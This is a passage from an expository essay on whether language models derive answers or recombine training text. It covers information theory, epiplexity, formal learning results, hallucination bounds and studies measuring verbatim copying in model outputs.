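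A page of reasoning before an answer is weak evidence that the model derived the answer, because long reasoning can also help a model recite. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether leading models reproduce values from published chemistry datasets to three figures. Claude Opus 5 did so more than half the time on two of the datasets. Reasoning helped models retrieve stored values, although the mechanism is unknown.

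### Why a count of new sentences does not refute the view

A program could be trained on a single sentence, "the dog saw the bird that chased the cat", and record only which word follows which. After "the", it would record "dog", "bird" and "cat". The word "cat" ends the sentence, so it has no successor, and each of the other words has one.

The program starts with "the" and repeatedly picks a recorded successor at random until it reaches "cat". It might write "the dog saw the cat", which is a new sentence. It might also write "the dog saw the bird that chased the bird that chased the cat", and it can add any number of further birds, so its sentences have no maximum length. It will also write "the dog saw the dog saw the cat", which is new but not English. If it picks the three successors of "the" equally often, then on average 14 out of every 27 outputs appear nowhere in its training text,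 even as part of the sentence.

If the program passes through "dog" or "bird" *n* times before it reaches "cat", it could have written any of 2ⁿ strings. For *n* = 100 that is about 10³⁰ strings, all from a record of ten word pairs, counting the start and end of the sentence as words. The counting argument correctly implies that the program doesn't store these strings whole, but every pair of neighbouring words in them comes from the one sentence it was trained on.

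These sentences don't answer questions, so a form letter is a better comparison. Suppose a shop's computer has the template "Dear ___, your order of ___ will reach ___ on ___" and fills the blanks from each customer's order. With 10,000 surnames, 1,000 products, 5,000 towns and 365 dates, it can produce about 1.8 × 10¹³ letters from one template and 16,365 list entries. Nearly every letter is new, and each gives the customer the right details.

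Filling in blanks is already more than looking up replies by McDermott's standard, but the recombination view doesn't require a lookup table. The count rules out a store of complete answers but not a store of pieces, including the skills that a model must combine in SKILL-MIX.

Sums are harder to explain this way. A word-pair program trained on written sums can't add, because each digit of a total depends on digits much further back. Using more of the preceding text doesn't help if the program still needs an exact match. Kambhampati describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a "3001-gram" model, one that predicts each token from the 3,000 before it. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens, so a literal table of what followed each long sequence would lack an entry for almost every new question.

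The theory of approximate retrieval therefore depends heavily on what "approximate" means. In this theory, the network responds to a new sequence as it would to some similar old ones, but which similarities count is left unspecified. If two sums are similar because the same rule for carrying applies to both, approximate retrieval is hard to distinguish from a learned procedure.

### The argument from information

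Another argument for the view doesn't depend on how the network operates. Without outside tools, a model's output depends only on its parameters, the prompt and the random choices made during sampling. Training produced the parameters, and the random choices contain no information about the world. So any information about the world in the output must have come through the training or the prompt.

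Information theory has an exact version of this. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning B reduces one's uncertainty about A, on average. Smoke and fire have mutual information, to use Yetman's example. Let W be some feature of the world, X the data that somebody has about it, and Y whatever they compute from X, with or without random choices. The data-processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it, is

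I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing data can't add information about the thing the data describes. For a language model, the data X is the prompt and everything that shaped the parameters, including any scores from reinforcement learning, and the output Y is the answer.

This is a serious limit for arbitrary facts. If birthdays fall evenly over 365 days, a stranger's birthday contains about 8.5 bits of information. If nothing in the training or the prompt bears on it, I(X; W) is zero, and the model can't do better than a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, whatever it computes.

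The inequality is much less informative about the 20-digit sum. The two numbers in the prompt determine the total, so the inequality permits a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether or how the network can find it. In mathematics generally, a set of axioms determines all the theorems that follow from it. A proof would therefore add no information for somebody with unlimited computing power, yet mathematicians still have to look for proofs. Similarly, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, just as the factors determine their product, but most people would need much longer to find the factors than to multiply them.

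### Information for a limited learner

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so standard measures imply that the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet the network takes up megabytes, and the program plays better than any human. The researchers trace the conflict to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the trained network from the short descriptions, and so would learn nothing from seeing the result of thousands of hours of computation.

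Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Suppose the learner can afford T steps of computation. Of all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's own length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has the program. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

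S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no fast test can distinguish from real randomness. That output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as possible and almost no epiplexity.

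Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether simple rules can produce structure worth learning. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can learn from the data it produces.

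A second experiment bears on the defence that models learn by parroting. Each example gave an incomplete table of the probabilities with which eight symbols follow one another, then a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the complete table. The program that produced the data only had to look up probabilities. A model predicting the next symbol had a harder task, because it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. The trained models' final error matched that of a predictor that used the given probabilities and estimated the rest. The models had learned a method of estimation that the program never used.

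Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective story, an example they take from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Learning to predict text can therefore require procedures that the text's writers didn't follow.

None of this violates the data-processing inequality. AlphaZero didn't discover any fact about the world that the rules of its games left open. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular new task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated histories, but their epiplexity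 can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. So the training material may determine an answer that the learner still has to work out.

### What a person works out from schooling

If every answer a model derives counts as drawn from its training, the same must be true of people. A woman who learned column addition at school can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Her information about the total comes from the two numbers and her schooling, and the data-processing inequality applies to her too, but we would still ordinarily say that she worked the answer out.

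Millière and Buckner are comfortable with the comparison. They point out that empiricist philosophers such as Hume have held that sufficiently flexible copying of patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity. On that view, a model that blends patterns from its training text could still be intelligent or creative.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues can reply that a person means something by an answer and gives it to somebody, while a model does neither. This may be an important difference, but it doesn't tell us where the digits of a correct total came from. Chollet grants that the way these models learn is "not entirely unlike" the way the brain does. He denies that they understand requests, on the ground that a change from "rewrite" to "rephrase" can alter the result even though it tells the model nothing new about the task. (Survey designers know that people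 are sensitive to wording too.)

Kambhampati admits it is hard to tell whether a person is remembering or reasoning. He says interviewers may once have learned how a candidate thinks by asking "Why are manhole covers round?", but now they mostly learn who has practised on interview questions. He counts a shortcut as reasoning only if whoever uses it can establish from first principles that the result is right. In two studies from his group, language models of 2023 did worse when they checked their own answers, because they accepted wrong ones and rejected right ones. His standard is demanding for people too, since plenty of adults who add correctly could not explain why carrying the 1 works.

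## The case that finite rules have unbounded use, and the limit on it

The rules for column addition work for numbers of any length. On the third view, a language model that adds correctly has such rules in its parameters, so it can give far more answers than it could store.

The idea is older than computers. The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote, in a work published in 1836, that language makes "infinite use of finite means". In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky made the phrase famous and applied it to grammars, which are finite sets of rules that produce unlimited sets of sentences. Two rules are enough:

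1. "It rained" and "it snowed" are sentences.
2. If A and B are sentences, so is "if A then B".

Rule 2 applies to its own results, so there is no longest sentence. "If if it rained then it snowed then it rained" is hard to follow, but the rules permit it. The word-pair program that wrote about dogs and birds had no longest sentence either, but it couldn't follow these rules, because every "if" needs its own "then" and the program had no way to count how many were still needed. Chomsky argued in 1957 that no device with a fixed number of internal states can keep this count however deeply the sentences nest. Following even these two rules without limit requires memory that can grow.

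### Ignoring boredom and death

Nobody can understand a sentence with a thousand nested clauses. Block reports Chomsky's view that the mechanism for understanding language has no such limit, and that people fail because of distraction, boredom, madness, lack of memory and death. Block imagines a critic using this view against his lookup-table machine. The critic argues that, if we ignore these obstacles, a person could keep up a sensible conversation of any length, while the machine would still have to stop when its stored conversations ran out.

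Block concedes this. But he replies that to describe such an ideal speaker, the critic has to separate the language mechanism from memory and motivation, and assume that the mechanism would stay the same if the speaker had more memory. Block's behaviourist opponents could not accept a description that relies on inner mechanisms. The assumption could also be false, since memory might be so bound up with language processing that it makes no sense to talk of the same mechanism with more memory.

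Separating a rule from the limits on applying it is harder for a trained network than for Levesque's Book B, where the person only needs more paper. The leading models that made no mistakes on 100-digit sums missed a few at 300 digits. A defender can call those misses slips in applying a general rule, while a critic can take them as evidence that the models never had one. Since a defender could excuse any failure as a slip, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what help should remove the errors, such as room for working, and then test whether it does.

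Being able to converse forever wouldn't prove much anyway. Block supposes that people can remember at most two hundred years of conversation. A lookup table whose conversations repeated every thousand years could then go on indefinitely without anyone noticing.

### What a fixed window allows

Strictly speaking, a language model's capacity is finite, because its vocabulary and context window limit the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts that fill the window, and shorter ones hardly add to the total. Current windows are far longer, but even a window of a million tokens allows a finite number, about 10⁵,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. If the model reads digits in groups of three, two 1,500-digit numbers would fill the 1,000-token window, so a prompt asking for their sum would not fit.

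A model can write past the end of its window if the oldest tokens drop out as new ones arrive. But under greedy sampling, the window's contents determine the next token. If the window holds 1,000 tokens, its contents must repeat within about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, and from then on the model produces the same text in a loop. Random sampling can break the loop, but it doesn't bring back the tokens that dropped out.

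The usual remedy is to let the model write to and read from a store outside the window. Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer similarly had a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape. With such a store, Mohsenvand's small model added 1,000-digit numbers, and the outside program could have held longer ones.

A language model can also use the working it writes out as memory, as long as the working fits in its context window. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so they perform a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token, however hard the question is. If a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there.

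*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) summarises the main theorems on what written working adds. They concern idealised transformers whose internal numbers gain digits slowly as the input gets longer. Without working, such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit can solve by adding components, but not layers, for longer inputs. With working, it can solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. If its numbers were infinitely precise, it could carry out any computation.

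Mathematicians believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Ordinary addition and multiplication are in TC⁰, so the theorems don't imply that a model needs to write out intermediate steps for a 20-digit sum. The difference between the two classes is more likely to matter for a calculation with nested brackets, where each result feeds into the next.

The proofs also assume that the context window grows with the problem, and they construct parameters that make a transformer imitate a known algorithm step by step. Training may not find such parameters. Writing out working may not help when there is no algorithm to imitate. Yu, Gao and Zhang prove that for some collections of *N* questions and answers, a transformer needs roughly *N* parameters to get every answer right, whether or not it writes out any working.

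### What examples can teach

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, argue that a model can't learn the meaning of "every", which applies to lists of any length, from a finite number of examples. They imagine a model that reads lists such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue" and has to judge whether each list is consistent with "Every object is blue". If training has covered lists of up to *n* objects, many rules fit all those lists but disagree about longer ones. If the model gave every possible rule equal weight before training, as Asher and colleagues assume, the examples give it no reason to prefer the rule that people follow.

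This is close to Kripke's puzzle about "quus". The conclusion depends on the equal weights, because a learner that favours simple rules would choose "reject any list with an object that isn't blue" over a rule that changes after *n* objects. Another version of their proof relies on a language model giving longer strings lower probabilities, since each probability is a product of more factors. But a model could give a long list a tiny probability and still answer correctly when asked whether everything on it is blue.

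An older and more general result about learning from examples comes from a game that Mark Gold described in 1967. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates. A "language" here is any set of strings, and the list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opponent then shows the learner only strings from the chosen language, one at a time. Strings may repeat, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is, but is never told whether the guess is right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

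Gold proved that for many simple lists no learner can be sure of succeeding. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses sequences of equally spaced whole numbers. Some start somewhere and go up for ever, and others run for ever in both directions. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 upwards". A successful learner has to guess this at some point, because it might be the truth. The opponent then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues for ever, the opponent shows every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

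Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task to producing new strings from the language instead of naming it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the language and hasn't yet been shown by the opponent. This is easy for sequences with equal gaps. A learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely continue with 13, 16 and 19 without knowing where the sequence starts or whether the true gap is 3 or 1, because every candidate that contains both 7 and 10 also contains those numbers.

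The task gets harder if the opponent may add any finite collection of stray numbers to the sequence. The learner can't be certain of any answer, because every number it has seen so far might be stray. But it can take the two largest numbers it has seen and add their difference to the larger one. Once the opponent has used up the stray numbers and shown enough of the sequence, the two largest will both belong to the sequence, and every later answer will be right. The learner can't tell when it has reached this point.

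Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds at this for every countable list of infinite languages. Their algorithm uses only what they call critical languages, which fit all the examples and lie entirely inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. It takes its next string from the last critical language it has found. Using the earliest language that fits can fail permanently if that language contains all of the true language plus other strings, because no example will ever rule it out.

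Suppose the candidate languages are, in order, all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the true language is the even numbers. The opponent first shows 12, which fits all four. Neither the even numbers nor the multiples of 4 are critical yet, because neither set lies inside the multiples of 3. The last critical language is therefore the multiples of 3, and the learner wrongly answers 3. The opponent then shows 4, which rules out the multiples of 3. Each of the three remaining languages contains the next, so the multiples of 4 are now the last critical language, and the learner answers 8. This is correct because 8 is even, although the learner is using the wrong language.

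The general proof works the same way. Only finitely many languages come before the true one on the list. Each of them that doesn't contain the whole true language lacks some string that the opponent must eventually show, and that string rules the language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the true language is critical and stays so. Any critical language further down the list is contained in the true one, so the learner can safely use the last critical language.

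On this account, a learner can keep producing new and correct strings indefinitely without storing them or knowing the rule behind them, but there is no general limit on how many examples it needs first. A valid string can also be false, as "The Moon is made of cheese" is in English. The learner may also draw its strings from an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) defines a stricter goal, generation with breadth, which requires the learner to be able to produce every valid string it has not seen.

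Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps every example, but a trained language model doesn't keep its training text. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator that sees only the current example and has no memory of earlier examples or its own outputs. The paper proves that such a generator can still succeed for every countable list, on two conditions. The opponent must not repeat any example infinitely often, because otherwise an example that leads to a mistake could keep coming back. The generator must also output an infinite set of strings at each step, because it has no record of which strings the opponent has already shown.

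Without memory, the generator can guarantee less coverage. With five candidate languages, it can guarantee only that its sets will repeatedly cover at least a sixth of the true language. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve this guarantee, however many it remembers, because the opponent can make them all uninformative. Letting the generator choose which examples to keep does help. Keeping one raises the guarantee to a third of the language, keeping two raises it to a half, and keeping three raises it to the whole language. All these generators, though, have the great advantage of starting with a list of candidates that includes the true language.

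### What rules can't supply

A model's memory also limits how many answers it can get right when no rule connects them. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of answers to *N* yes-or-no questions. A model with *B* bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ states, so it can produce at most 2ᴮ of those sets. With 10 questions and 3 bits, it can produce at most 8 of the 1,024 possible sets.

The model may still come close to sheets it can't produce. If it is allowed to get a share *e* of the answers wrong, each of its own sheets is close enough to about 2^(*N* × h(*e*)) possible truths, where h is the binary entropy:

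h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

For arbitrary facts all 2ᴺ truths are equally likely, and the model's sheets have to come close to nearly all of them. So *B* + *N* × h(*e*) must be at least about *N*, and when *B* is smaller than *N* the lowest possible average error satisfies

1 − h(*e*) = *B*/*N*

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a more general version that allows more than two answers per question and questions whose answers the model never saw. They also show that an ideal code can come as close to the limit as one likes when there are enough questions. For a 70-billion-parameter model with the estimated capacity of 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits, the limit is as follows:

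| Arbitrary yes-or-no facts | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy from storing some answers and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% |
| 10¹² | 79% | 62.5% |
| 10¹³ | 59% | 51% |
| 10¹⁴ | 53% | 50% |

Accuracy falls towards the 50% expected from random guessing. A model can do better than storing the answers that fit and guessing the rest if it stores some information about every answer, though this leaves every answer uncertain. Suppose there is one bit of memory for every three answers. If the bit records one answer exactly and the model guesses the other two, it gets two out of three right on average. If the bit records whether most of the three answers are "yes", and the model gives the majority answer to all three questions, it gets 75% right on average.

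Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of imperfect storage in real models. They paired random made-up names with random digits from 0 to 9 and trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, to store the pairs in Qwen3-8B. As the number of pairs grew, the error rate on pairs the model had seen rose towards 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Larger adapters delayed the rise. Another model began to fail on reworded questions before it began to fail on the original wording. The experiment doesn't test the formula exactly, because nobody knows how many usable bits an adapter has.

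They also tried questions that shared underlying facts, so that one stored label settled several answers. The model could then handle more questions before it became overloaded. Addition is an extreme case of this sharing. Someone could ask a yes-or-no question about every sum of two 20-digit numbers, such as whether the tenth digit of the total is odd. No model could produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers to all these questions, but only one set is correct, and a few rules are enough to produce it. The rules take up the same amount of storage however many sums people ask about, while each new arbitrary fact takes up more.

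A model needs facts as well as rules. It may have the rule that a maternal grandmother is a mother's mother, but to name someone's maternal grandmother it must also have stored who that person's mother is and who the mother's own mother is. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information that a model holds about its training data into the rules, the facts that the rules don't determine, and any further record of which examples were in the data. All three share the model's limited capacity, so a model can generalise well from its rules and still confuse facts with falsehoods. In the paper's experiments, adding examples that combined several facts didn't necessarily help the model tell true individual facts from false ones, though larger models did better.

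### Why some answers come out false

When a language model lacks a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer instead of declining to answer. Engineers call this a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on how often this happens from the number of facts that appear only once in the training text.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 true statements about who ate what for lunch, and 500 of them appear just once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, then gives a 50% chance (500/1,000) that the next true statement of this kind will be new. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur, it must assign about half of its probability to lunches that aren't in the text. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones among these from invented ones, and far more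 lunches could be invented than took place, so nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

For *n* training statements, and with a probability of at least 99%, their simplest bound is

false-statement rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

This assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The bound also requires many possible falsehoods. In *Innovation* (2026), the condition is that the probability of meeting an unseen fact must exceed an error term, which shrinks as the unseen statements come to outnumber the facts. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the third term alone is 0.82 and the bound is nearly useless. For lunches, which have many combinations of people, dishes, places and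 reasons, the term is close to zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and cover birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to give false answers about at least 20% of them. They derive this by using the language model as a classifier. Given an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, the classifier accepts any statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice the classifier's, minus corrections for miscalibration and for a shortage of possible errors. So a calibrated model can't reliably produce the true birthdays if nobody could learn to recognise them.

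Neither result makes false answers unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and note that later training can reduce false statements while worsening calibration. They also find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it predicts text very poorly.

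Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making confident guesses partly because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

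A model that is allowed to decline must still distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that was trained on every fact of some kind and only has to identify which claims are among them. The facts follow no pattern, and false claims vastly outnumber them. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy under the usual training loss is to assign the same high confidence to all the facts and some of the falsehoods. Accepting every fact but only one falsehood in 1,024 takes 10 bits of memory per fact. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, a model with that much memory will still accept nearly a thousand falsehoods per fact.

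A more cautious model can do better. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the smallest share β of falsehoods that a model must accept if it recognises a share α of the facts and has *R* bits for each:

β ≥ 2^(−(*R* + h(α)) / α)

With 10 bits per fact, a model that recognises only half of the facts could cut the share of falsehoods it accepts from one in 1,024 to about one in 4 million. Limited memory therefore means a trade-off between false answers and unnecessary refusals. A model that can look facts up in an outside source avoids this limit because it doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

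Another argument for unavoidable errors does not depend on memory. Guo and Li list it among arguments from the limits of computation. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli made it in 2024, using a method called diagonalisation. They number the models in an infinite list and number the questions too. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, however large or well trained it is. If the procedure returns to each model infinitely many times, every model makes infinitely many mistakes.

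The construction is sound, but the "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models, and nothing in the argument connects them to questions people ask. A model could make infinitely many mistakes of this kind and still add every pair of 20-digit numbers correctly. It could also reply "I don't know" to a question designed to defeat it, which would leave the question unanswered but wouldn't be a false statement.

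## How much of what models write matches their training text

If a model produces new answers by rearranging its training text, a search of that text should find the pieces. The number found depends on the minimum length counted as a match and on what the model was asked to write.

Researchers measure copying in two ways. One is to search the training text for stretches that match something a model has written, which shows how much the model copies in a particular use. The other is to give the model the beginning of a passage from the training text and see whether it produces the rest, which shows how much it could reproduce if someone tried to make it.

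### Searching the output for old text

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The novelty of a text at length *n* is the share of its *n*-grams that do not occur in the training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with letters in place of tokens. Suppose the training text is "hello world" and the model writes "lloyd". One of the five letters ("y") is new, as are two of the four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triples ("loy" and "oyd") and both runs of four letters. The novelty of "lloyd" is therefore 20% for single letters, 50% for pairs, 67% for triples and 100% for runs of four.

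Short sequences of tokens recur in everyone's writing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 2.5 billion pairs, and a training text of several hundred billion tokens will contain most of the pairs a writer is likely to use. So a measure of how much a model's writing overlaps with its training text means little without the same measure for human text of the same kind.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of how original models' text is compared with people's. The researchers gave GPT-2 and three smaller models the openings of documents held back from training. Each model wrote continuations of about 1,000 words, which the researchers compared with the human authors' continuations. The smaller models had learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia. Only 2–3% of the two-word sequences they wrote were absent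 from that text, compared with 6% in the human continuations. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Nearly every sequence longer than six words was new, and at those lengths the models wrote a larger share of new sequences than the people did. The models also wrote sentences with new grammatical structures, and GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness".

But GPT-2 occasionally reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training text caused this. The Wikipedia collection had 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition. One 100-word passage that all three smaller models reproduced appears in the collection 56 times.

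Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with much more data. They used the Pythia models, whose training text, the Pile, is public and contains 334 billion tokens. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote 500 documents without a prompt. For human text, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date.

| Length of run, in tokens | New runs, Pythia-12B | New runs, human text |
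|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

The model's training text contains 92% of the token pairs it writes but only 7% of its ten-token runs, so the same output could be used to argue that the model copies or that it doesn't. Both figures are close to those for text written by people. At ten tokens, though, the human figure is 2%, so the model repeated more than three times as much. Many of the repeated runs were pieces of software licences and standard code.

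This contradicts the earlier finding that models are more original than people over long runs. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and of their training text may explain the difference. The choice of human text probably matters too. When they compared Pythia's output with a held-back part of the Pile, Pythia looked more original than people at every length. But 13.6% of the held-back documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training part, apparently because the collection contained duplicates. The human text in the 2021 study also came from held-back documents, so duplicates may have made those models look more original too.

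The share of new text differs more between sampling settings than between the model and people. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, which favours more likely tokens, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%, with the model's parameters unchanged. Larger models also copied more. The longest run ending at a given token that also appeared in the training text averaged 4.2 tokens for a model with 70 million parameters and 6.2 for one with 12 billion. The average for human text was 4.7, so the smallest model repeated less than people did.

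### Ordinary requests to chat models

Few people ask a model to write a document from nothing. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested chat models popular in 2024 on 3,696 everyday prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda. They measured how much of each reply consisted of passages of at least 50 characters (eight to ten words) that also appear word for word on the web.

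The developers of these models have not published their training text, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web pages collected up to March 2022. This misses copying from later pages and from private sources. (It can also find a match on a page that the model never saw.)

The average share of text that matched ranged from 7% for Gemini models to 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models. Explanatory writing matched at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles matched most, at over 27%. When people wrote stories, explanations and film reviews, the median share was zero. Their film reviews averaged over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 contained verbatim copies of older reviews from the same site.

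Two people could easily write some of the matching text independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Other stretches, including part of an explanation of how microwaves heat food, appear on only a handful of pages. To test whether memorization contributed, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. Articles about the earlier events matched almost twice as much, although the style of news writing was presumably the same for both.

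Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the replies contained a matching stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included code for setting up a web server and 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. When the researchers told the models not to reproduce existing text, the average share of matching text for Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%, so many of the matches can't have been necessary for the task. Even then, the models occasionally reproduced passages of 600 or 700 characters.

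### Near-copies

A search for exact runs misses paraphrases. If a model copies a twenty-word sentence but changes the tenth word, no matching run is longer than ten words. Code is especially easy to disguise because renaming every variable doesn't change what the program does. In tests reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), each new name split a match in two, and exact search did much worse than another method at finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens.

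Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured close paraphrases as well as exact matches. Their Creativity Index takes the share of a text's words that fall outside any run of at least *L* words found on the web, and adds up this share for different values of *L*. Human novelists scored 52% higher than the models when only exact matches counted, and 103% higher when close paraphrases counted too, so exact matching had missed more borrowing in the models' text than in the novelists'. The comparison is hard for the models because the human texts came from published books, popular poems and famous speeches.

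Lu and colleagues also found that training with human feedback, which turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, lowered the index by 30% on average. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when comparing OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, with its assistant version. The share of five-word sequences that were new rose from 41% to 71% on one-line poems, and rose on the other two tasks as well. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues suggest the results differ because they searched the model's own training text, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web pages. But they compared only one pair of models.

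Whether people do better also depends on the task. For the one-line poems, only 36% of the runs in the human examples were new, about half the assistant's figure, though any human line that was already online would have lowered that score. For puzzles about making do with household objects, the figures were 60% for people and 56% for the assistant. Originality in this sense doesn't guarantee quality, since random gibberish would score close to 100%. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature, the output became more original, but beyond a certain point it was also much worse.

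### Prompting with the start of a passage

Researchers usually test what a model can reproduce by giving it 50 tokens of its training text and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and also learned from the Pile. They found three regularities:

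- Larger models reproduced more. Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete.
- Models were more likely to complete a passage if it occurred more often in the training text.
- Longer prompts recovered more. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

All three relations are log-linear, so multiplying the size, the repetitions or the prompt length by a given factor adds about the same number of percentage points each time. The percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

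To check how many of these passages were simply predictable, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

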